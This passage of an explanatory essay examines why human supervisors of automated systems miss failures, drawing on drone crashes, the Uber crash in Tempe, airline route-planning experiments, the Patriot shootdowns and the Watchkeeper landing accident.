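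O'Hara and Michelson credit these examples to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, but they name no report and give no date or place for the lost aircraft. The examples are therefore second-hand, and the kill switch story lacks the details needed to check it. O'Hara and Michelson also say in their slides that 80% of Predator mishaps involved human error due to design faults. An Air Force study found the same proportion, attributing 12 of 15 crashes to human factors, but FlightGlobal reports that it gave different causes, pilot skill and poor teamwork.

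The mechanisms are still plausible. If a pilot gets each step of a procedure wrong once in 1,000 tries, a 22-step procedure goes wrong about once in 46 tries. It also takes so long that a pilot in trouble may not finish it. The kill switch mistake has a precedent in the Second World War, when crews of B-17 and B-25 bombers crashed after confusing their controls. Engineers solved that problem by giving the handles different shapes, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. A remote pilot who stops the engine by mistake also lacks a warning sound, because nobody in the control station can hear the engine go quiet.

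Mode confusion is harder to fix by reshaping a handle. It happens when one control does different things in different modes and the operator is wrong about which mode is active. If a joystick turns the camera in one mode and the aircraft in another, an operator who pushes it left to follow a truck may turn the aircraft instead. A pilot in the cockpit would feel the turn begin, but a remote operator sees the picture move left, as expected, and may push further.

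Operators can miss a warning because it is hard to find or because there are too many others. Aviation Today (2005) links some Air Force drone mishaps to instruments, sensory feedback and automation that led to "channelized attention", in which the operator concentrates on one thing and misses the rest. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021), in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*, describe a Texaco oil refinery in Wales where 275 alarms were active in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994. Of these, 87% had high priority, although an industry guideline recommends only 5%. Moving every hard-to-find warning to the front of a drone's display could therefore leave the operator with too many alarms.

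People in aviation had known about many of these faults for decades, but drones did not have to meet the same standards as crewed aircraft. After a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B crashed in April 2006, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, questioned this difference in standards. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reports that the board was especially concerned about design, certification and pilot training.

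### Long shifts and lost practice

According to Hart, real low-workload drone missions last 8 to 12 hours, two to three times as long as the longest experiment above. Crews also work at night because the missions run around the clock. Heinrich and colleagues warn that rotating shifts in windowless rooms can disrupt the body's daily rhythm and worsen complacency among satellite controllers, whose work is similarly remote and monotonous. Rest only partly solves the problem, since the soldiers in the Army simulator had all slept at least six hours the night before and their performance still fell after 15 minutes.

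Automation causes skill fade, the loss of ability through lack of practice, by doing the tasks that would otherwise keep operators' skills current. An operator who flies 200 missions a year and has to take over by hand on 1% of them would do the hardest part of the job only twice a year, probably in the worst conditions. Simulator sessions can provide the missing practice, but only for failures that the trainers have thought of.

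### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator employed to supervise it was looking at a phone. The operator was behind the wheel, so neither distance nor a slow data link can explain the lapse. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash second by second.

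The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software. At about 10 p.m., it was traveling at roughly 45 mph when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, at a place without a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
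| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, changing several times | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the lane | Software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | Software held off braking for one second, with no alert |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, still in the car's path | Alarm sounded; software planned a gradual slowdown |
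| 0.02 | | Operator turned the wheel |

The designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to detect that she was crossing the road.

Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the engineers did not design the car to alert the operator when the pause began. If the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

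The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the center console, where the phone was, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The second-best performer in the boredom experiment switched attention in a similar way and did well, but a car at 44 mph covers almost 100 meters in five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

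*Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) traces the death directly to two design decisions: the choice not to alert the operator when the vision software was having difficulty, and the lack of any means of detecting a distracted operator.

The timing supports the first charge only if we assume an early alert. An alarm when the pause began, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have been too late, because a driver who applied full braking half a second later would still have hit the woman at more than 25 mph, instead of 39.

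An alarm at 3.8 seconds, when the software began repeatedly changing its classification of the object, would have left enough time. But the same alarm would have sounded whenever the software classified an object with low certainty, and operators who hear many needless alarms learn to ignore them. Detecting the operator's distraction avoids this problem, and the car already had a camera pointed at the operator.

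The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's light regulation. The investigators wrote that research on monitoring automation for failures consistently showed that "humans are very poor at this task".

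Uber itself caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked the video from inside the cars. In the autumn of 2017 it nevertheless went from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the collision, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

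The operator chose to break a rule she knew by watching television that evening. Nobody could have predicted her particular lapse, but it was much easier to predict that some operator would have one. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. If operators had a serious lapse on only one trip in 1,000, there would have been about 50 on this route alone, and any of them could have coincided with a pedestrian in the road.

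When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second pause and put a second person back in the car. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor.

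## How wrong automation misleads the person checking it

An alert, trained operator looking at the right screen can still let a bad decision through if the automation has already shaped how they see the problem. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation or to miss what the automation did not flag. Many safety arguments assume that this bias is rare. Designers admit that their software will sometimes produce a poor plan, so they require a person to approve the plan and expect that person to recognize a poor one.

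### Thirty pilots and one bad suggestion

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested that expectation with a program for rerouting an airliner in flight. Their 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning the program and then worked through four flights that had run into bad weather.

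The program came in three versions, with ten pilots assigned at random to each:

- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
- In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- In the automatic version, the computer showed a suggested route as soon as the flight began. Pilots could still sketch routes or ask for others.

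Layton and colleagues chose the third flight because they knew the automatic suggestion would be poor. The aircraft was flying from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, with thunderstorms scattered along the way. Some storms reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The program treated the weather forecast as certain. With its default limits of no turbulence and no rain, it found a route to the east that was clear on the forecast map but ran between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. A western route was better, and the program would have suggested it to any pilot who relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain.

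The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the route, or at least the direction, that the computer suggested. The sketching group never saw the suggestion.

| Flight | Computer's suggestion | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | North, close to a storm (reasonable) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North, with a tailwind (best) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
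| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two storms (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North, slightly shorter (reasonable) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the third flight, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out detailed routes in more than one direction before deciding, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. The four in the automatic group who went wrong therefore do not seem to have trusted the computer blindly. Several of them compared its eastern suggestion with a western route and rejected the western one only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They took the eastern route because it was the one left, and never considered what would happen to it if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had picked.

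Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, and the first flight offers a better one. Pilots who sketched built their route one leg at a time, so at one point they had to choose between turning towards the destination and staying north for longer. To choose, they zoomed in on the map, saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm, and began to wonder whether the storm might move. Six of the ten took a wider path. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and saw nothing wrong with it. Both routes were acceptable on that flight, but judging a finished route this way is dangerous when the forecast matters more.

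The third-flight result is weak evidence on its own. If the program version made no difference, a gap at least as large as four pilots against one would still appear about 30% of the time (two-sided Fisher test). The researchers would have needed more than 30 pilots per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 10% and 40%. The first-flight difference is much stronger evidence (p < 0.004). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a suggestion changes how pilots examine a route, but only weak evidence that it leads more of them to accept a bad one.

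All the pilots also flew the four cases in the same order, so those in the automatic group had seen two sound suggestions before the poor one. Some of the effect may come from trust they had developed in the program over the previous half hour. An airline pilot using such a program at work would have seen hundreds of sound suggestions, which could strengthen the effect.

The experiment doesn't support removing the computer's suggestions. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers turned south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map. On the third flight, one sketcher went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another arrived at the computer's poor route without any help, by choosing each waypoint for its distance from the nearest storm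 and never comparing whole routes. Layton and colleagues conclude that "keep the person involved" is too simple a rule, because people who do all the planning themselves make different mistakes.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, added 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and help reroute them. The 30 pilots in the paper appear to be those from the original study, so only the dispatchers are new evidence. Smith, McCoy and Layton conclude that a recommendation that arrives while the person is still working out what the problem is can affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. An approval step at the end comes too late to prevent this, because the person giving approval has already been looking at the problem in the computer's terms.

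### Criticizing the operator's plan

If an early suggestion from the software misleads people, designers could have the person make a plan first and the software then check it for faults. Such software is called a critiquing system. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines it as a program that takes a description of the problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and returns a critique. The centre recommends these systems when giving the software complete knowledge is impractical, or when users are unwilling to hand over the decision. For example, a program can warn that one leg of a route passes too near a storm even if it can't judge whether the whole route is the best one.

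Guerlain and Smith, two of the flight-planning research group, tested this approach with colleagues in a hospital laboratory task. Their 1995 paper, *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, describes a study in which medical technologists identified antibodies in a patient's blood in each of four cases. One group used a critiquing program and the other had no decision support. The group with the program misdiagnosed significantly less often across the four cases (p < 0.000005).

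A result like that is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a p-value doesn't measure how many mistakes the program prevented. The comparison also doesn't show whether criticism is safer than advice, which is the most important question here. Both groups had to reach their own diagnosis, one of them with help. The experiment would have needed a third group that saw the same software's proposed diagnosis first.

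Software that critiques a person's plan can also be brittle. Suppose the flight-planning program had critiqued routes on the third flight, using the same default limits and still assuming the forecast was accurate. It would have flagged the turbulence on the western route and nothing on the eastern one, and a pilot might have taken the lack of a warning to mean the eastern route was acceptable. Critiquing protects against a gap in the software's knowledge only if the person has thought about that gap before the critique appears. Dispatchers usually have time to do this, but missile crews do not.

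A newer airline tool combines both approaches. Flyways, from Airspace Intelligence, alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of its suggestions during a six-month trial that began in 2020. That rate doesn't show whether they could tell good suggestions from bad, because dispatchers who accepted both equally often could have produced the same figure. An airline could find out by measuring the acceptance rate separately for suggestions that later proved poor.

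Layton and colleagues proposed another remedy in which the computer shows the best route on each side of the storm and leaves the choice to the pilot. Having to choose might lead the pilot to look at the details that sketching brought up. Current AI models could extend this by producing many alternatives with a written argument for each. Users might still fixate on the options they are offered and miss a better one, as the researchers warned. If every alternative came from a model that treated the forecast as certain, comparing them would not reveal the mistake. None of the experiments described here used a current AI adviser, so they do not show how well people catch such an adviser's mistakes in this kind of work.

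### Does more automation make a worse supervisor?

Mica Endsley, the former Air Force chief scientist, summarized decades of research on this problem at a 2018 workshop on drones in civil airspace. She said it had shown that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to know the critical information and be able to take over (National Academies, *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies*, 2018).

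Endsley's statement covers both the amount of automation and its reliability, which can vary separately. A program that flies an entire mission may fail often, while a simple altitude warning may almost never fail. The experiment with students supervising four drones suggested the opposite of Endsley's claim about reliability, but only for software that made frequent mistakes.

Her claim can also be true while better automation still makes the system safer. Suppose a program gives bad advice once in 100 decisions and its supervisor misses 30% of the bad advice. Three decisions in 1,000 then go wrong. If an improved program gives bad advice once in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor now misses 60% of it, only 0.6 in 1,000 go wrong. Errors fall by a factor of five even though the supervisor misses twice the share of bad advice. But the supervisor now catches only 40% of the bad advice, so a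 safety case that still assumes 70% would greatly overstate the supervisor's contribution.

Most of the pooled evidence concerns the amount of automation. The main attempt to combine it is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which Jamieson and Skraaning later criticized in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two "degrees of automation". The degree rises when software does more of a task or takes over later stages of it. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The flight planner's automatic version had a higher degree than the sketching version because it chose a route as well as calculating the fuel.

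For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 when the rankings match perfectly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
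| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. More automation went with better routine performance and less effort, but also with lower situation awareness and worse performance when the person suddenly had to do the task by hand. Researchers named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

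They also reported that the damage was greatest when the software went from analyzing information to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Designers might therefore let software interpret the data and leave the choice to the operator. But only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, so the result needs more testing before it becomes a design rule.

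These results are also hard to apply to someone who checks the automation's advice. In the meta-analysis, the automation broke down completely and the operator knew it had stopped, but a bad suggestion gives no such signal. The meta-analysis also counted cases where people followed wrong advice as evidence of poor situation awareness, along with questionnaires and direct tests of what the operator knew. Whether people follow wrong advice because of poor situation awareness is an open question. The pilots who chose the eastern route had looked at the storms, the turbulence and at least one alternative, so they knew a good deal about their situation but used that knowledge badly.

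### Students and nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning object that the lumberjack effect comes mostly from laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They picked out the four of the 18 experiments that used participants who were not students. In two of these, military personnel supervised simulated drones. More automation went with worse routine performance in one, the opposite of the usual benefit, and made no difference in the other. Airline pilots did better with more automation, while air traffic controllers showed no effect on anything measured. Only the controllers' experiment tested what happened after a breakdown.

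They then added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant's control room and runs complex, realistic scenarios. The operators worked with four levels of procedure automation. Neither their performance nor their workload changed with the level, but their awareness improved greatly as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, set out the full case that the trade-off does not carry over to experts doing realistic work.

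Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had used an unsuitable kind of automation and measured awareness poorly. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the effect, and that the experiment may have been too small to detect it. The point about size also applies to the meta-analysis, which counted every result that was not statistically significant as no difference. A zero for a small group of controllers could mean that automation had no effect on them or that there were too few of them to tell.

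Expertise alone can't reconcile the two sides. The airline pilots in the flight-planning experiment were experts too, and Layton and colleagues found no relationship between their flying experience and how well they did. *Novices as models of expert operators*, from a test facility of the US nuclear regulator, concludes that student novices can stand in for experts in studies of workload. It is less clear whether they can in studies of spotting bad advice, since that depends on knowing what good advice looks like.

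The kind of automation probably matters more. A nuclear operator watching software carry out a written procedure already knows the steps and can compare each one with what the plant does next. Watching the procedure run may also free the operator to follow the plant as a whole, which would explain the better awareness. The flight planner's mistake, by contrast, was in an assumption about the forecast that the screen didn't show, and the pilots had no procedure to compare the route with.

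This suggests that more automation would do little harm where its actions are visible and the operator knows what to expect, and more harm where it relies on a hidden assumption and produces a plausible result. Skilled operators would then help most in the first situation. An experiment could test both predictions. Human factors researchers call the visibility of what automation is doing "transparency", and *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes tests of it in a full-scope nuclear simulator. For the flight planner, though, a label on the eastern route stating that it was safe only if neither storm moved would have been more useful than a display of each step of the calculation.

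*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines how the level of automation affects workload and trust in simulated nuclear plant operation. Both measures are useful, but an operator can be relaxed and appropriately trusting on average and still accept the one instruction that is wrong. It is more informative to give skilled operators a bad recommendation that looks good and count how many reject it.

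### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a first-hand account of how this happened. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns.

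Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorizes it, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in far more crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley and colleagues judged the rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army advised leaving automatic mode off.

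That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army came home very confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of what research on automation implied for air defense, but it had no effect. Over the following years, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training.

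In the first shootdown, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to defend itself against such a missile. Commanders responded to the shootdown by ordering units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode.

The second shootdown happened because of how that safeguard worked. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, where making a launcher ready also ordered it to fire, and the first available one fired. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor approached the false missile's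 expected position, it switched on its seeker, which found the F-18.

In both shootdowns, an operator was present and the crew was paying attention. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a threat label from the system and little time to question it. Their problem was harsher than the pilots', who could spend several minutes with a weather map, because an air defense crew sees most of the sky through the same radar that made the mistake. In the F-18 case, the standby rule gave a person the final decision, but it failed because the only command for getting ready was also the command to fire.

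The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case because it found there was enough evidence to abort the interception after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. He argues that the crews did what they had been trained to do, under commanders who overestimated the system's reliability. His view deserves some caution because he had predicted the trouble and has a stake in having been right. But it is compatible with the board's finding, since the evidence may have been on the screen and the training may have made it unlikely that anyone would act on it.

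The general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked Hawley's organization how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This is partly the vigilance problem that drone operators have, but Hawley also points to the crew's training. US policy requires "positive human control" of air defense weapons but has never clearly defined it, and in his experience officials consider the requirement met when there is a "warm body" at the console. He argues that if the crew lacks the training to question the system, the weapon is in practice fully automatic.

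The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It increased oversight of the decision to fire. It also now trains crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them how to query the system about its classifications, though it did not lengthen the training much. The Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defense, and when Hawley wrote in 2017 it still controlled every Patriot shot. This gives the decision to people who can draw on more than one battery's radar picture, but a ballistic missile may land before they give permission.

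## Taking over control in time: handovers and lost links

A person who takes over from automation needs enough time to do it. A handover works only if

time before harm > detection + link delay + understanding + action

Detection is the time until the operator notices that something is wrong, and understanding is the time they take to work out what it is. Link delay is the time signals take to travel in both directions. Action lasts until the vehicle has recovered, so it includes the vehicle's response time.

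Suppose a drone under satellite control is 1,000 feet above the ground when it starts sinking at 1,500 feet per minute. It will hit the ground in 40 seconds. An operator who checks the altitude every 20 seconds may take that long to notice, and the satellite link adds about half a second. If the operator then takes 10 seconds to find the cause and the aircraft takes 8 seconds to level off, the total is 38.5 seconds and the drone narrowly avoids crashing. If finding the cause takes 12 seconds instead, the total is 40.5 seconds and the drone crashes.

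Link delay and simple reaction time are easy to measure. The time an operator needs to understand a fault varies much more, because it depends on how unusual the fault is and what the screens show. Average takeover times are also a poor guide, because half of all takeovers come too late if the time before harm equals the median takeover time.

Cars leave the least time to take over. Even an attentive driver in the Tempe crash would have had only two to four seconds. The crew of an aircraft at 15,000 feet may have a quarter of an hour, but they can still run out of time.

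### Faults that the automation hides

Automation can use up most of the time available to take over before anyone knows there is a problem. An autopilot cancels disturbances, so it also cancels the early symptoms of a growing fault. The aircraft stays on course until the autopilot reaches the limit of what the controls can do, and then the autopilot can no longer hold it there. Woods calls this collapse decompensation.

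Suppose ice is building up on one wing. To keep the wings level, the autopilot has to move the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, half a degree further every minute. They can move 20 degrees, so the aircraft flies straight for 40 minutes. Now suppose the autopilot switches itself off and the ailerons return to the center. If each degree of missing correction rolls the aircraft at one degree per second, and nobody can recover it beyond a 60-degree bank, the operator has

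60 / (0.5 × t) seconds

where t is the number of minutes the autopilot has been compensating. After 4 minutes, the operator would have 30 seconds. After 40 minutes, the operator has 3, and the first sign of trouble may be the autopilot switching off.

How the autopilot hands over control also matters. If it held the ailerons at their limit while alerting the operator, only further ice growth would go uncorrected, and with the same numbers the aircraft would take two minutes to reach 60 degrees. The operator would still have no spare aileron to counter a gust. An alert at half the limit would come 20 minutes earlier, but it would also sound in harmless conditions that need a lot of aileron. Woods's examples include a control algorithm he developed with two colleagues for "bumpless re-engagement" after a fault in flight.

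Real faults can build up in this way. One of two Watchkeeper drones that the British Army lost in 2017 stalled after ice in its airspeed probe "eventually confused its flight-control systems", according to Janes. Investigators believed a computer failure had disabled a backup component on the other. A backup can also hide a fault, because the aircraft flies normally on the remaining equipment. The next failure then leaves no time to take over.

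### The Nogales crash

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, which the Air Force calls the MQ-9, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the crash from recorded data and interviews.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who operated the camera. Either console could fly the aircraft. Each had a lever whose function depended on what the console was being used for. On the console flying the aircraft, the forward position let fuel flow to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle, the position that would stop the engine if that console were flying the aircraft.

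| Time | What happened | Automation or human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 03:32:57 | The pilot's console froze | Automation |
| Before 03:32:57 | The pilot moved to the camera console without using the checklist or matching the levers | Human |
| 03:32:57 | Control passed to the camera console, whose lever was in the middle, and the fuel valve closed | Both |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appeared, with the same tone as every other warning | Automation |
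| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appeared, and the nose went up and then down | Automation |
| 03:35:03 | The station lost all data from the aircraft; the crew had decided to switch off its ground transmitter | Human |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hit a hillside | |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The technician in the station remembered the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too. If that had been true, switching off the transmitter would have been sensible, because it would have made the aircraft start its automatic lost-link procedure and climb. But the aircraft had no engine power, so it kept descending until hills blocked the radio signal, and the crew could not reconnect.

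The crew had 122 seconds between the warning and the loss of data, and did not work out the cause in that time. The warning had appeared four seconds after the fuel valve closed, and the direct radio link added almost no delay. Moving the lever forward would have taken a second or two, though the engine would then have needed time to restart. An instructor who came in shortly after the crew switched off the transmitter looked at the console and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions.

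Automation may have used up part of those two minutes. The autopilot was holding the aircraft's altitude. The aircraft pitched up and then gave a speed warning, as one would expect if the autopilot raised the nose to make up for the missing power until the aircraft became too slow. If so, it partly hid the engine failure for up to 47 seconds. The single warning tone didn't help either, because the technician thought it meant the loss of a satellite connection.

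The crew also shortened the time it had to respond. The aircraft stayed in the air for about 17 minutes after the engine stopped, but the crew switched off the transmitter after two, which ended any chance of an immediate restart. Keeping it on might not have given the crew the other 15 minutes, because the aircraft might soon have dropped out of the radio's line of sight. That month, the FAA had raised the patrol altitude from 13,000 to 15,000 feet to maintain that line of sight. From 15,000 feet, at its average rate of descent, the aircraft would have fallen to 13,000 in about three minutes.

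The pilot had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours and the older Predator, whose console had no such lever to match, for 519. Training records showed that the pilot had not completed the modules on handover procedures, and the agency had allowed the pilot to fly only if an instructor was in the control station. But the instructor was in a building across the ramp, and the pilot was calling by cell phone.

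The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the missing instructor as the probable cause. It listed the repeated console failures, poor maintenance and weak oversight as factors. A log recorded 16 earlier freezes in less than five months. Before this flight, a technician had dealt with another freeze by swapping the processor cards between the two consoles.

A console that could not take control until its lever matched the other console's would have prevented the accident, because the pilot could then have skipped the checklist without stopping the engine. Preventing the freezes would also have worked, but investigators could not reproduce them in two days of tests, so nobody knew what to repair. The first of the 22 recommendations in the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) was to modify the aircraft to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, but the board did not specify how. The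 second was to provide distinct warnings in order of urgency, which might have saved the aircraft later in the sequence, but only if the pilot had responded correctly.

### Rules for a lost link

The preset rule for a lost data link is usually to hold position, return, land or terminate the flight by deliberately bringing the aircraft down. Each of these depends on other things still working.

The Predator B's lost-link procedure was written for an aircraft with a working engine. Unless the aircraft was already near or above a preset altitude, it would go to full power and climb for 51 seconds. It would then follow a series of waypoints until the link returned. It could not land by itself, so if the link never came back, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. A contractor had chosen the waypoints using a satellite-image website, and the agency checked them on the same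 site, where some images were up to three years old. Neither used any other method to confirm that the waypoints avoided populated areas.

The settings for the Nogales flight also contained an altitude error. The FAA's permit required the aircraft to stay at its last assigned altitude after losing the link, within a reserved block between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, but the pilot who prepared the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet. Even with its engine running, the aircraft would apparently have descended out of the airspace controllers were keeping clear for it. Controllers expected it to fly at 15,000 feet along the route it had taken after earlier lost links, and the crew did not tell them which route it would follow.

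An aircraft can't return home if the wind is stronger than it can fly against. In January 2018, a small police-type quadcopter, the Aeryon SkyRanger, met winds above its limits over Brixton in London. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the position warning and the automatic attempt to return home together triggered a software error. The aircraft began to land where it was instead of at home. On the way down, it lost its link, probably because it had drifted behind a five-story building, and it hit a tree.

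An automatic landing is also dangerous if the operator can't stop it. In June 2018, a DJI Phantom 4 Pro surveying a site in Worcester unexpectedly displayed a landing warning and began to hover. The pilot tried several times to take control but couldn't, and the drone descended into a building (AAIB, 2019).

Terminating the flight is the last resort. On the PW Orca, an electric drone, the termination system cuts the motors, opens a parachute and moves the ailerons to start a spin, which reduces how far the aircraft travels forward as it falls. The AAIB notes that the system acts automatically if the aircraft descends faster than 2,000 feet per minute, and a pilot can also trigger it. The parachute needs at least 60 meters of height to be fully effective. At 2,000 feet per minute, an aircraft falls 60 meters in about six seconds, so a fault close to the ground can leave too little height for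 the parachute to be fully effective.

Like an immediate landing, termination is safe only over clear ground, and the aircraft usually cannot check this. During a test over Salisbury Plain in December 2025, a navigation fault carried an experimental fixed-wing drone out of its permitted area. According to the AAIB, the flight was deliberately terminated only after confirmation that the drone was over a safe place. An automatic rule that acted the moment control failed would have skipped that check. Waiting was also risky, since the drone could have flown on towards a town. The operator has since added a fallback to other navigation sources and a clearer alert for the pilot.

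No single lost-link rule suits a whole flight, because the ground below changes. Operators can change the rule as the aircraft moves, and the Nogales station stored three lost-link routes for different areas. But what the aircraft does after losing its link then depends on whether someone entered the right settings while the link was working.

The failures that trigger a rule can also disable the systems it depends on. If a Watchkeeper loses satellite navigation, it can calculate its position from the data link. If it loses both, it has to fall back on inertial navigation. An enemy who jams both signals could therefore make the aircraft start its return procedure just as its position estimate begins to get less accurate.

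### The Watchkeeper crash at Boscombe Down

Watchkeeper is a half-ton surveillance drone that Thales UK developed for the British Army. Its operators send commands such as "land" or "abort", and the onboard software moves the control surfaces. The operators cannot fly it by hand, so they take over by changing the rules that the software follows.

On 2 November 2015, a crew tried three times to land one of these aircraft, WK006, in low cloud at Boscombe Down in southern England. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reconstructs the events to within fractions of a second. The radar and beacon that normally guide the landing had failed, so the aircraft was using satellite navigation. It also had two laser altimeters, which measure height by bouncing light off the ground. On each approach, the light bounced off cloud just beneath the aircraft, and both altimeters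 showed less than one meter when the aircraft was more than 300 feet up.

A reading below one meter made the software start looking for a touchdown. The aircraft had no switch on its main wheels to detect one. An earlier prototype did, but Thales found that such switches could break, especially on rough landing strips, and replaced them with a calculation. The software registered a touchdown if, for a tenth of a second,

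acceleration measure − pitch rate > 7

The acceleration measure is in meters per second squared. The pitch rate is in degrees per second and is negative when the nose is dropping. In a real landing, the jolt of the main wheels raises the acceleration measure while the falling nose lowers the pitch rate. But on these approaches, the aircraft started too high and dropped its nose at up to 12 degrees per second to reach the correct path. At that pitch rate, any acceleration measure above −5 passes the test.

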